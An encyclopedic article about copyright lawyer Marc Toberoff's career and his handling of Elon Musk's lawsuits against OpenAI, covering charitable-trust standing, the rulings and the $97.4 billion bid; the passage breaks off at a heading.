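# Marc Toberoff, Toberoff &amp; Associates and Elon Musk's lawsuits against OpenAI

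## Toberoff's career and how he took over Musk's case

Marc Toberoff is an American copyright lawyer and film producer based in Malibu, California. Since 2024 he has represented Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. He alleges that Altman and others turned the charity into a business for their own gain. Another law firm filed Musk's first suit, in a California state court. Toberoff took over in the summer of 2024, filed a larger case in federal court that August and ran its strategy, though Steven Molo of the firm MoloLamken was Musk's lead lawyer at the trial in 2026. Musk lost because the jury found he had sued too late.

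Before that, Toberoff had spent most of his career in Hollywood. According to *The Overlord's Underdog*, Tom Dotan's (2026) profile for Vanity Fair, he went from Columbia Law School to a New York firm that fired him, then worked briefly for the director Robert Altman and spent some years as an assistant to the producer Elliott Kastner. His firm, Toberoff & Associates, is small. Stuart Manashil, a talent manager who works with him, describes an office with just Toberoff and one assistant, while Toberoff says he has a full team. At early hearings in the OpenAI case, he faced more than a dozen lawyers from three large firms, sometimes with one associate beside him and sometimes alone.

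Toberoff rarely charges by the hour. He finds writers, or their heirs, who may still own part of an old film or television property, works out what they own, and takes a share of the rights fee if a studio makes something from it. Where he can, he also negotiates a producer's credit and fee for himself. This gives him a stake in the film as well as in the client's claim, and much of the argument about him is about that stake.

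The method began when a screenwriter's son showed Toberoff a box of his father's papers, including a letter about *Combat!*, a 1960s war series the father had created. Toberoff found that under the Writers Guild's collective agreement, the creator of an original series keeps certain rights, including film rights. A studio was then planning a *Combat!* film with Bruce Willis, and its lawyers produced a contract in which the father had waived those rights. Toberoff answered that the father was only a beneficiary of the guild's agreement, so only the guild could waive the rights, and it never had. The studio offered to settle. Toberoff asked for more money and, when he saw that he would get it, also asked to be a producer. The studio never made the film.

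### How authors take back old copyrights

Most of Toberoff's later cases rest on a part of US copyright law called termination. Authors often sell a work before anyone knows what it is worth, so Congress gave them and their families a second chance to bargain. An author can end a transfer signed before 1978 once 56 years have passed since the copyright began. If the author has died, a surviving spouse, child or grandchild can do so. They have five years in which to end the transfer, and must give the owner written notice two to ten years ahead. In 1998 Congress lengthened copyright terms by twenty years and gave those who had missed the first chance another at 75 years. It also let the executor of an author's estate act if no spouse, child or grandchild survived. A separate section covers transfers that authors themselves signed from 1978 on, which can generally be ended after 35 years.

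The right covers only US copyright, and a studio may go on selling films it has already made. If a writer produced the work as an employee, the employer counts as its author and the writer has nothing to take back. A writer who promised never to terminate can still do so, because the right applies "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". Toberoff used the 35-year rule to recover the US copyright in the script of *Friday the 13th* for its writer, Victor Miller, and an appeals court upheld the result.

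### The Dukes of Hazzard

The case that made his name was about what an old contract covered, not termination. In 2004 Warner Bros. announced a film of the television series *The Dukes of Hazzard*, and the show's creator, Gy Waldron, called Toberoff. The series had grown out of *Moonrunners*, an obscure 1975 film whose producer, Robert B. Clark, sued. Clark argued that Warner had bought television rights in 1978 and that nothing in the contract let it make a movie, according to The Movie Blog, which was relaying a report in The Hollywood Reporter.

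In June 2005 Judge Gary Feess granted a preliminary injunction, which bars a party from doing something until the court decides the case. The party seeking one generally has to show that it will probably win and that waiting for trial would cause harm that money couldn't repair. Feess ordered Warner to cancel the release and ordered copies impounded. Judges seldom do this to a finished film. Techdirt's *Unknown Movie Rights More Expensive Than Jessica Simpson For Dukes Of Hazzard* (2005) noted that Warner had already begun promoting this one.

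Toberoff had offered to settle for $1.25 million before production, but he now asked for $36 million. Warner reportedly paid $17.5 million, fourteen times his first offer. The case settled without a final ruling on ownership, so it mainly shows how much a plausible claim is worth a few weeks before a release date.

### Superman

In 1938, Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster sold Superman for $130 to the company that became DC Comics. Toberoff's best-known litigation was for their families, and accounts of it differ a good deal from the courts' final decisions.

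Siegel's widow, Joanne, and daughter sent termination notices in 1997, inside the 56-year window. DC, by then part of Warner, contested the notices, and the two sides negotiated. On October 16, 2001, the family's lawyer, Kevin Marks, settled the last open point by telephone with Warner's general counsel. Three days later he wrote that the family accepted and set out the terms in five pages. According to the Authors Guild's *End of the Road for Siegel and Shuster Heirs' "Superman" Battle?*, the deal was worth $3 million up front and 6 percent of gross revenues. DC's lawyers sent a long draft contract in February 2002. It made Joanne Siegel furious, and she wrote in May that "after four years we have no deal".

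Toberoff had meanwhile formed a joint venture with Ari Emanuel, then the head of the Endeavor talent agency. District Judge Otis Wright recounted these events in his 2013 ruling in *DC Comics v. Pacific Pictures Corporation et al*. In August 2002, the two men offered the Siegels $15 million for their rights. Marks passed on the offer to the family and warned them that he believed they already had an agreement with DC. The family dismissed Marks in September and signed with the joint venture in October. In 2004, Toberoff sued to have a court confirm the termination.

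He won in March 2008, when a district judge held that the 2001 talks had produced no binding contract and that the Siegels had regained their share of the copyright in the first Superman story. Dotan's profile credits Toberoff with winning back Siegel's half, and the Copyright Society's *Marc Toberoff*, a promotional biography, lists the Siegel heirs among clients he has "successfully represented". Neither mentions that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision in January 2013. The judges found that the terms in Marks's letter were definite enough to be binding. *Larson v. Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc* (2013), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, quotes the rule they applied, which is that under California law people can bind themselves before the full paperwork exists if the terms are "sufficiently definite that a court could enforce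 them".

The family then argued that Joanne Siegel's letters of 2002 had cancelled the deal. Wright (2013), in *Joanne Siegel et al v. Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al*, rejected this. In those letters the family had denied that any contract existed, so the letters could not give notice of cancelling one. The family had also never raised the point in more than eight years of litigation. The appeals court affirmed in 2016, leaving the Siegels with the deal that Marks had accepted for them fifteen years earlier (Loeb & Loeb, *Larson v. Warner Bros. Entertainment, Inc*, 2016).

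The Shuster estate lost for a different reason. Shuster died in 1992 without a wife or children. In an agreement with DC that year, his brother and sister settled all claims and granted the company any rights they had in return for $25,000 a year. In 2003 Toberoff served a termination notice for the estate under the 1998 amendment. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the estate, two to one, in *DC Comics v. Pacific Pictures Corporation* (2013). The majority read the 1992 agreement as replacing the 1938 sale. Because the 56-year and 75-year rules apply only to transfers signed before 1978, the estate had nothing left to terminate.

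Toberoff's side had a serious argument, because the 1992 agreement did not mention the 1938 sale and the siblings had no termination right to bargain with until Congress extended that right to estates in 1998. The dissenting judge, Sidney Thomas, agreed on both points and doubted that the siblings had authority to sign before a court had dealt with the estate. The majority relied on its own precedent, under which families may give up an old transfer and make a new one at any time. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2014, which left the ruling for DC in effect, according to JD Supra.

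DC had brought that case in 2010 and named Toberoff personally as a defendant, accusing him of luring both families away from deals they had already made. Dotan reports that the case "was dismissed", but only part of it was. DC won on the Shuster copyright. The heirs conceded that their agreements with Toberoff's company about rights they had not yet recovered were contrary to the copyright statute. The Ninth Circuit added that the heirs and Toberoff, "their attorney and business partner", appeared to have broken federal regulations by not disclosing the venture in the 2003 notice.

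DC's claims that Toberoff had wrongly interfered failed because DC brought them after California's two-year deadline. DC said it had learned the crucial facts only in December 2008, when it received an anonymous document called the "Toberoff Timeline", along with papers probably stolen from Toberoff's firm. Wright rejected this argument. Under the discovery rule, the two years start when a claimant has reason to suspect wrongdoing, even without proof, and DC had held copies of the agreements since November 2006. No court therefore decided whether Toberoff had done what DC alleged. Thirteen years later, Toberoff's client Musk also lost to OpenAI because of a missed deadline.

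DC also asked for $500,000 in legal fees from Toberoff and his company alone. Wright refused, writing that the motion "smacks of animus", according to Courthouse News. He found that Toberoff and his clients had not been unreasonable in exploring an unsettled area of copyright law.

Studio executives tend to be less kind. Several told Dotan that Toberoff is in effect a copyright troll, and one called him "an ambulance chaser". They expect to pay people who own rights, and mostly object to his manner. They say he agrees to terms and then reopens them, and they resent his insistence on becoming a producer. Some studios drop a project when they learn he is involved. Writers' representatives credit him with getting money for people whom studios had stopped paying. Mike Simpson, the agent for the director Tim Burton, calls him "a godsend" from the artist's point of view. Toberoff had secured the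 US rights to *Beetlejuice* for one of its writers and the estate of another, and the sequel that followed took in more than $400 million.

Both descriptions fit the record. Toberoff can hold up a film because his clients often do have a right, or a good enough claim to one that a studio would rather not test it in court. The Superman case is harder for his admirers to defend, because DC did test the claim, and after a decade in court the families were roughly where they had started.

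### OpenAI before the lawsuits

Like many of Toberoff's clients, Musk wanted a say over something he had parted with years before. But he had given OpenAI money rather than a copyright, so he could not use copyright termination.

Altman had approached Musk in 2015 with the idea of a nonprofit "Manhattan Project" for artificial intelligence that would keep Google from dominating the field. Musk agreed to fund it. He contributed more than $44 million over five years according to his complaint, or about $38 million according to accounts at the trial. He also helped recruit Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist.

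By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more money than donors would give. Musk says that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, proposed a for-profit company and that he refused, telling them to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a non-profit". OpenAI says that everyone, including Musk, agreed that a for-profit was necessary, and that the talks failed because he wanted to control it or attach it to Tesla. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month.

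In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later, in return for a license to OpenAI's technology, among other things. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Musk started a competing company, xAI. That November, OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within five days.

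### The state suit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in San Francisco Superior Court on February 29, 2024. Irell & Manella, a prominent Los Angeles firm, represented him, and Toberoff had no part in drafting the complaint.

The complaint's main claim was breach of contract. It called the contract the Founding Agreement, a promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. Nobody had signed a document of that name. Musk's lawyers assembled it from OpenAI's Delaware certificate of incorporation and from emails, including a June 2015 exchange in which Altman outlined the project and Musk replied "Agree on all". Local News Matters quotes the certificate's most important wording, which commits OpenAI to charitable purposes and rules out the "private gain of any person". The wording on openness is weaker: the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the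 public benefit when applicable".

This is a weak basis for a contract. A certificate of incorporation is a filing with a state, and Musk was not the other party to it. "Will seek to" and "when applicable" leave the company wide discretion. The emails set out a plan, but not how long it would bind anyone or what a donor could do if it changed. Marks's letter in the Superman case was informal too, but it recorded an offer, an acceptance and five pages of terms. OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the contract "never existed" and was "a fiction Musk has conjured" to claim a share in the success of a venture he had abandoned. Joe Dworetzky, the former litigator who covered the filing for Local News Matters, thought the serious questions might be less about Musk than about how a Delaware nonprofit has to behave.

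In an unusual request, Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and Q*, a system then in development, were artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Microsoft's license covered only technology short of AGI. Had a judge agreed with Musk, GPT-4 would have fallen outside the license, and Microsoft would have lost the contractual basis for products it was already selling. But researchers had no accepted test for AGI, and the license left the decision to OpenAI's nonprofit board. Musk's complaint relied on a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers described GPT-4 as an early version of AGI, though they also called it incomplete.

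OpenAI answered Musk in public as well as in court, publishing a post on March 5, 2024 that included several of his old emails. According to the post, Musk sought majority ownership, control of the board and the role of chief executive in 2017. In an email from early 2018, he endorsed attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla as its "cash cow". In a January 2016 exchange, Musk replied "Yup" after Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced and that OpenAI did not need to share its science.

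That reply badly damaged the claim that Musk had a firm promise of open technology. The emails about money are less conclusive. They show that Musk would accept a for-profit company that he ran, which is awkward for his lawsuit in defense of a charity, but not that he agreed to the structure OpenAI adopted after he left.

Musk wanted a second opinion. He called Ari Emanuel, a friend of more than fifteen years and Toberoff's partner in the Superman venture, who told him to bring Toberoff in. "He looks at things differently than other lawyers," Emanuel told Dotan, saying this was because Toberoff doesn't bill by the hour.

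Toberoff had only just begun advising on the suit as a June hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss approached. According to Dotan, at six in the morning on the day before the hearing, he was on a yoga mat at home in Malibu, telling Musk's team by telephone to "pull it now". He already wanted to bring a new and bigger case, and he feared that a ruling against Musk would hurt that case. He had good reason to worry. A plaintiff who voluntarily withdraws a suit without prejudice can generally bring the claims again, whereas a loss would have given OpenAI a decision to cite against the next complaint and might have barred some claims.

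Musk withdrew the suit hours before the hearing, so no judge ruled on whether the Founding Agreement was a contract. Toberoff took over the case within weeks and filed the new complaint in federal court on August 5.

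## The federal complaint and who may enforce a charity's promises

Toberoff's federal *Complaint* (2024) had fifteen counts, beginning with fraud, whereas the state suit had five, beginning with breach of contract. He alleged that Altman and Brockman used the idea of a charity to win Musk's backing and then went into business with Microsoft. Law360's *Elon Musk Takes 2nd Swing At Suing OpenAI Founders* (2024) described this alleged scheme as a "long-con". Toberoff wrote that the "perfidy and deceit are of Shakespearean proportions," which ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI* quoted.

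A fraud claim could avoid the problem with the Founding Agreement because it doesn't require a contract. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention counts as a false statement of fact. But Musk would have to prove what Altman and Brockman had privately intended years earlier. Toberoff kept the contract claims but placed them later in the complaint. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers told the court the Founding Agreement was now "lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint".

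He also sued under RICO, a federal racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organized crime. Private plaintiffs like it because they can recover three times their losses. But they have to show that the defendants ran an enterprise through a pattern of particular crimes, which is hard to do in a dispute that is basically about business.

On November 14, 2024, Toberoff replaced this with a *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) of 26 counts and 107 pages, in which he called OpenAI a "market-paralyzing gorgon". He wrote that OpenAI had promised investors it would become fully for-profit within two years and that it was trying to cut off its rivals' funding. The complaint added Microsoft as a defendant. Musk's company xAI and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, joined Musk as plaintiffs.

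Most of the new counts were antitrust claims. One relied on a federal ban on serving as a director or officer of two competing companies at once. Reid Hoffman, an investor, had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017 and on OpenAI's from 2018 to 2023, and Deannah Templeton of Microsoft had attended OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer until July 2024. In another, Toberoff alleged that Altman let investors join OpenAI's October 2024 funding round only if they agreed not to fund competitors. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk adds Microsoft to suit against Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the passage.

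Only xAI could claim to have lost money that way, so Toberoff needed it as a plaintiff. But xAI competed with OpenAI, which had already called the suit part of Musk's "increasingly blusterous campaign to harass OpenAI for his own competitive advantage", according to Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024).

### Shivon Zilis

Zilis worked for Musk, has four children with him, and was a member of OpenAI's nonprofit from March 2019 to March 2023. In 2017 she carried messages between him and the other founders. That August she emailed Musk the corporate structure that Altman and Brockman wanted. "This is very annoying," he replied. "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."

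In September Musk told the founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied directly to him that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" The other assurances came through Zilis. Brockman wrote to her that he would like to continue with the nonprofit, and Altman told her that he was happy to keep and continue supporting it. These messages were central to the fraud claim, and OpenAI later emphasized that some of them had reached Musk secondhand.

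She remained a go-between long after Musk had left. In February 2023 Altman asked her whether he should praise Musk publicly. Toberoff named her as a plaintiff because she had been a member of the nonprofit much more recently than Musk. But she had also been inside OpenAI while its for-profit arm grew, which made it harder for Musk to say that he hadn't known what was going on.

### Who can sue over a charity's mission

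Money given to a charity belongs to the charity, which must use it for the public. No single member of the public has much at stake, and if everyone could sue, charities would spend a good part of their funds on lawyers. American states therefore leave most of the enforcement to their attorneys general. OpenAI answered to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operated.

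California had loosened this rule somewhat. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the state's supreme court let a charity's trustees sue, partly because an attorney general can't watch every charity. The court extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust. It is difficult to say whether a donor has such an interest.

Toberoff tried two approaches. Musk sued in his own name as the donor who had created a charitable trust. Musk and Zilis also brought a derivative suit, in which they sued on behalf of OpenAI itself and accused Altman and Brockman of harming the charity by dealing with it for their own profit.

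The derivative claims failed quickly. California's law on self-dealing in charities limits who may sue to the attorney general, the charity's current members, directors and officers, and any "relator", a private person whom the attorney general authorizes to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in Oakland, noted that Musk and Zilis were no longer members and that past membership was not enough. Former directors are in much the same position. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court let directors who sue while in office continue their suits after losing their seats, but Musk had left the board six years before he sued.

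That left the attorney general, Rob Bonta, whom Musk and Zilis had asked to make them relators. Toberoff had also asked Bonta to join the suit. When Bonta did not answer, Toberoff named him as a defendant because the self-dealing claim could not go ahead without him. In April 2025 Bonta's office declined to join, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest. OpenAI (2025) noted in its motion for summary judgment, a request to decide the case without a trial, that Musk's application to be a relator had also failed.

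Musk did much better as a donor. The dispute centered on the Restatements, summaries of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. The second Restatement of Trusts, from 1959, expressly barred a settlor, the person who creates a trust, from suing to enforce a charitable one, but the third, whose relevant part came out in 2012, expressly allows it. In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers sided with the newer version in a footnote, citing "the modern trend in that direction". OpenAI raised the issue again that October, and she gave her full reasons in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

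OpenAI said that no California court had adopted this part of the third Restatement, and that under *Holt* a donor needs a right to get the property back in order to sue. The judge answered that California courts regularly use the third Restatement as an update of the second. She also relied on a 2005 case in which a donor had endowed a professorship at UCLA on certain conditions. The court let the donor sue even though, if UCLA broke the conditions, the money would go to another medical school rather than back to the donor.

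OpenAI's more inventive argument was that Musk had never given it any cash. The early money went through YC.org, a nonprofit that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later money went through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The fund owns the money, and the donor takes an immediate tax deduction but can only recommend where the money goes. The Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2022 that a man who thought his fund's fees were too high could not sue over them, and OpenAI argued that Musk had likewise given up any interest in the money.

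Gonzalez Rogers thought this stretched the precedent too far. The man in the earlier case had no right to advise on fees, while Musk was relying on a right he had kept and used, the right to recommend a grant to OpenAI. No one could point to a time when the intermediaries had refused his recommendation. OpenAI had also told Musk to use YC.org. If giving through an intermediary ended a donor's rights, she wrote, a great many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

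OpenAI had a stronger argument that no trust existed. Under the third Restatement, a gift for a specific purpose creates a trust, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Musk said he had attached two terms to his gift, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it be open source. OpenAI said these were only its own public commitments, which come with every donation. The judge left the question for trial, observing that a gift to a university "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the university already does medical research. The comparison is not quite exact, because a university does many things and a gift for medical research rules out most of them. A gift on condition that OpenAI remain what it said it was rules out much less. If that is enough to create a trust, almost any donor to a charity could seemingly sue.

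Jill Horwitz, a law professor who studies nonprofits, raised a more basic objection to the suit, arguing that if OpenAI has failed in its mission, the injured party is the public, which was supposed to benefit. Musk gave his money away and had no right to anything in return. Geeta Kohli Tewari, another law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a contract a donor cannot control whether a charity converts.

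The third Restatement's drafters wanted instead to honor what donors reasonably expect and to get charitable trusts enforced more often, and a large donor has both the knowledge and the money to sue. Horwitz seems right about who suffers the harm, but that doesn't mean only the state should be able to sue over it, particularly when the state may choose not to. Her point is stronger on remedies, and before the trial Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

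### The motion to stop the conversion

Toberoff filed *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* at the end of November 2024. He asked the judge to block four things until the case ended: agreements by investors not to fund competitors, the sharing of directors and sensitive information with Microsoft, OpenAI's conversion or any transfer of its important assets, and OpenAI's business with companies in which the defendants had a financial interest.

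OpenAI first replied in public, publishing a second set of messages on December 13 and saying in the headline that Musk had wanted a for-profit OpenAI. In November 2015, weeks before the launch, he had written that the structure did not seem optimal and that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating, he had a public benefit corporation registered under the name Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Sutskever and Brockman turned down his terms, telling him they feared he would end up with absolute control over AGI.

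The registration is stronger evidence than the emails OpenAI had released in March 2024, because it shows that Musk acted on the idea. His ultimatum to the founders about staying a nonprofit came within days of the registration, and the two are hard to reconcile unless he mainly objected to a for-profit company run by someone else.

At a three-hour hearing on February 4, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers criticized the motion as vague and broad but said that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). A month later, she denied all four requests in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

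Toberoff's evidence about the investors consisted of three newspaper articles and some declarations, submitted too late, that mostly repeated what people in the industry were saying. He had no statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had set no such condition. It had told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor. The judge also saw little sign of lasting harm to xAI, which had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

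The claim about shared directors came too late, because Hoffman and Templeton had both left OpenAI's board before Toberoff first raised it. When a defendant stops doing something only after being sued, a court can usually continue the case, because the defendant might start again. But a plaintiff who sues after the conduct has ended must show a real threat that it will return, and Toberoff's only evidence was interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving. The self-dealing request failed because Musk and Zilis had no standing.

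The question of the conversion was much closer. Gonzalez Rogers went through Musk's emails one by one and found no contract or gift document behind them. But she rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence its founders had sought his donations on these terms, and called the emails "highly suggestive". She weighed them against evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of winning a "toss-up", which is not enough for an injunction.

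On everything else she leaned toward Musk. If there was a trust, protecting it would serve the public, and she saw nothing unfair in holding Altman and Brockman to their commitments. She agreed that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would do "significant and irreparable harm", but noted that Musk's recent offer to buy OpenAI's assets undermined his own claim of such harm. She offered to try this claim in the fall of 2025, possibly along with the contract claims, if the rest of the case was postponed. The whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028.

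Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, thought Musk had come out ahead. In his reading, the judge found that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but wanted more evidence before acting, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). That is a fair reading of her remarks on the conversion, but too generous a verdict on the motion, three-quarters of which had failed for lack of evidence or standing.

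### Which claims survived

In April, Judge Gonzalez Rogers split the case into two phases and put most of the antitrust claims in the second. On May 1, she ruled on the motions to dismiss the first-phase claims in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025). A motion to dismiss tests whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would be legally sufficient, so the claims that survived were still unproved.

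| Claim | What Musk's side had to prove | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Musk gave property for a specific charitable purpose, and the defendants used it for something else | Survived and went to trial |
| Fraud | Altman and Brockman made promises they did not mean to keep, and Musk reasonably relied on them and lost by it | Survived; Musk dropped it before trial |
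| Constructive fraud | They owed him a special duty of trust and misled him in breach of it | Survived; Musk dropped it before trial |
| Express contract | The parties had agreed on terms in words | Failed, because the emails did not amount to a contract |
| Implied contract | The parties' conduct showed an agreement, which OpenAI broke | Survived; Musk gave it up in October 2025 |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants unfairly kept a benefit at his expense | Survived against OpenAI and went to trial |
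| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Microsoft knew of a breach of duty to Musk and gave substantial help | Survived, and again in January 2026 |
| California false advertising | Musk lost money because of misleading public statements | Failed, because he had helped write the main statement |
| Racketeering | The defendants ran OpenAI through a pattern of specified crimes | Failed, with leave to try again; out of the case by October 2025 |
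| Self-dealing and breach of duty to OpenAI | Altman and Brockman profited at the charity's expense | Failed for lack of standing |

The Founding Agreement claim survived for a few months as an implied contract claim. The judge then required Musk to choose between it and unjust enrichment, which doesn't depend on an actual agreement, and he chose unjust enrichment. The racketeering claim failed at first because, the judge wrote, setting up subsidiaries and developing technology are not crimes, and the remaining accusations had too little to do with how anyone ran OpenAI. Toberoff rewrote the claim three weeks later in the *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), but it failed again.

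OpenAI also argued that Musk had filed the fraud claim too late. The limit is three years, again subject to the discovery rule, and Altman had emailed Musk about the for-profit company in 2019. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the alleged promises were about the nonprofit itself, while the email was not, and that she could not settle the question on the record she had.

### The friend-of-court briefs and AI safety

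Some of the strongest opponents of the conversion had little interest in Musk's donations. At the end of December 2024, Encode, a youth-led group that had campaigned for the California AI safety bill SB 1047, asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief supporting the injunction. Such a brief lets an outsider advise a judge without becoming a party to the case. Encode argued that if AGI was close, the public had a deep interest in keeping it under the control of a charity legally bound to put safety ahead of investors' returns. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell backed the effort.

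In April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig submitted a brief for twelve former OpenAI employees. They said OpenAI's leaders had called the nonprofit's control essential to the mission and had used it to recruit staff, some of whom joined because of it. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had misled employees about agreements that stopped departing staff from criticizing the company. Eugene Volokh, Lessig's local counsel, later wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026) that he hadn't followed the case closely enough to have an opinion on it.

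Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the employees' brief, writing that it consisted of factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her. The ruling was reasonable because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss already assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true. But it meant that the people who could best describe what OpenAI had promised its own staff had no part in the decision on the motion.

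Many people in AI safety saw Musk, a competitor who had once sought control of OpenAI, as a poor advocate for a cause they shared. Discussing the March ruling with the nonprofit-law specialist Rose Chan Loui, the podcaster Rob Wiblin treated standing as a technicality and considered the judge's apparent sympathy on the larger issue much more important. Piedmont Exedra noted that the judge had similarly separated Musk's motives from the question of whether OpenAI was being true to its charitable purposes.

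The judge had accepted Musk's standing on that claim but doubted whether his gifts had created a trust. Some of these readers missed this and concluded that she would have blocked the conversion if someone with standing had asked. An attorney general would not have had to prove that the gifts created a trust, because OpenAI's certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" all of its property to charitable purposes, whoever had donated it. Bonta and his counterpart in Delaware could enforce that commitment without relying on Musk's emails.

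## The $97.4 billion bid and the fight over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would give up control of the business in exchange for shares. OpenAI objected to the word "conversion" because the nonprofit would continue to exist and would be very rich. That did not settle how many shares the nonprofit should get, a question Toberoff raised with the attorneys general.

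### What the nonprofit's control was worth

A charity can sell what it owns, but only for fair value, because selling for less would give some of the public's money to the buyer. Investors wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to part with its right to choose the board that ran the business and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. The profit right might be worth little if OpenAI did moderately well and an enormous amount if it built AGI. Nobody had ever traded either right, so neither had a market price.

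A buyer and a seller with opposing interests normally negotiate a price, but Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and also ran the for-profit. Every share given to the nonprofit would leave less for Microsoft, the other investors and the employees. OpenAI said independent financial advisers would determine a fair value. An attorney general could question the advisers' assumptions but had little to compare their valuation with.

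Xataka On put the nonprofit's expected stake at around $40 billion, based on OpenAI's valuation of $157 billion. If an outside bidder would pay $97.4 billion, directors who accepted $40 billion would have to explain why they had turned down more than twice as much. At the same valuation, $97.4 billion in shares would be 62 percent of the company, so the nonprofit would still control it. At the $300 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in March 2025, the same sum would be about a third of the company.

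California had dealt with this problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health providers became businesses and state regulators made them fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets, according to a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation. On December 6, 2024, before Toberoff raised the question of OpenAI's value, a deputy attorney general in Bonta's office asked the company for its restructuring plan and the value of its assets. The request was part of what The Markup (2025) described as an ongoing investigation.

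A month later, Toberoff wrote to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Reuters' *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit restructuring* (2025) reported that he wanted them to arrange competitive bidding. The Deccan Herald (2025) quoted OpenAI's spokesperson as replying that "Elon is engaging in lawfare". Toberoff told Dotan that neither attorney general responded.

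An auction is a poor fit for OpenAI's nonprofit, though it would have tested the price. The nonprofit exists to see that AGI benefits everyone, and selling control to the highest bidder could defeat that purpose however much money it raised. A buyer would also pay extra for sole control, which no single investor would have had under OpenAI's plan. Toberoff's best answer is that the nonprofit would lose control either way and should be paid for it.

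### The offer

On February 10, 2025, six days after the hearing on Musk's motion for an injunction, Toberoff sent OpenAI's board an offer for the nonprofit's assets. Mathews (2025) set out the terms in *Elon Musk sets May 10 deadline for $97.4 billion ‘all cash’ OpenAI*. The bidders offered $97.375 billion, which they expected to pay entirely in cash, and the deal would not depend on borrowing. They wanted access to OpenAI's books, records, financial projections, facilities and some of its staff. The price was negotiable, and the offer would lapse on May 10 unless the parties agreed on a sale or ended talks sooner.

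Musk signed the four-page letter. The bidders included xAI, Baron Capital Group, Valor Management, Atreides Management, Vy Fund III, Eight Partners VC and Emanuel Capital Management, the investment firm of Ari Emanuel, who had introduced Musk to Toberoff. TBPN Digest (2025) reports that Toberoff said the group would match or exceed any higher bid, and suggests that the offer would pressure the board to justify a lower price.

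Altman answered on X the same day, declining and offering to "buy twitter for $9.74 billion if you want". Musk called him "Scam Altman".

On February 12, OpenAI's lawyers filed the letter in court. One of them, Jordan Eth, argued that Musk couldn't try to acquire the nonprofit's assets while asking a judge to stop their transfer. Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw the bid if the board agreed "to take the 'for sale' sign off its assets" by halting the conversion, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Says He Will Drop $97.4 Billion Bid for OpenAI*. In effect, they were arguing that if OpenAI insisted on selling, it should sell at a market price.

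That is a coherent position on price, but it was hard to reconcile with the motion for an injunction, as the judge noted when she denied the motion in March. OpenAI's board had unanimously rejected the offer on February 14.

### Whether Musk meant to buy

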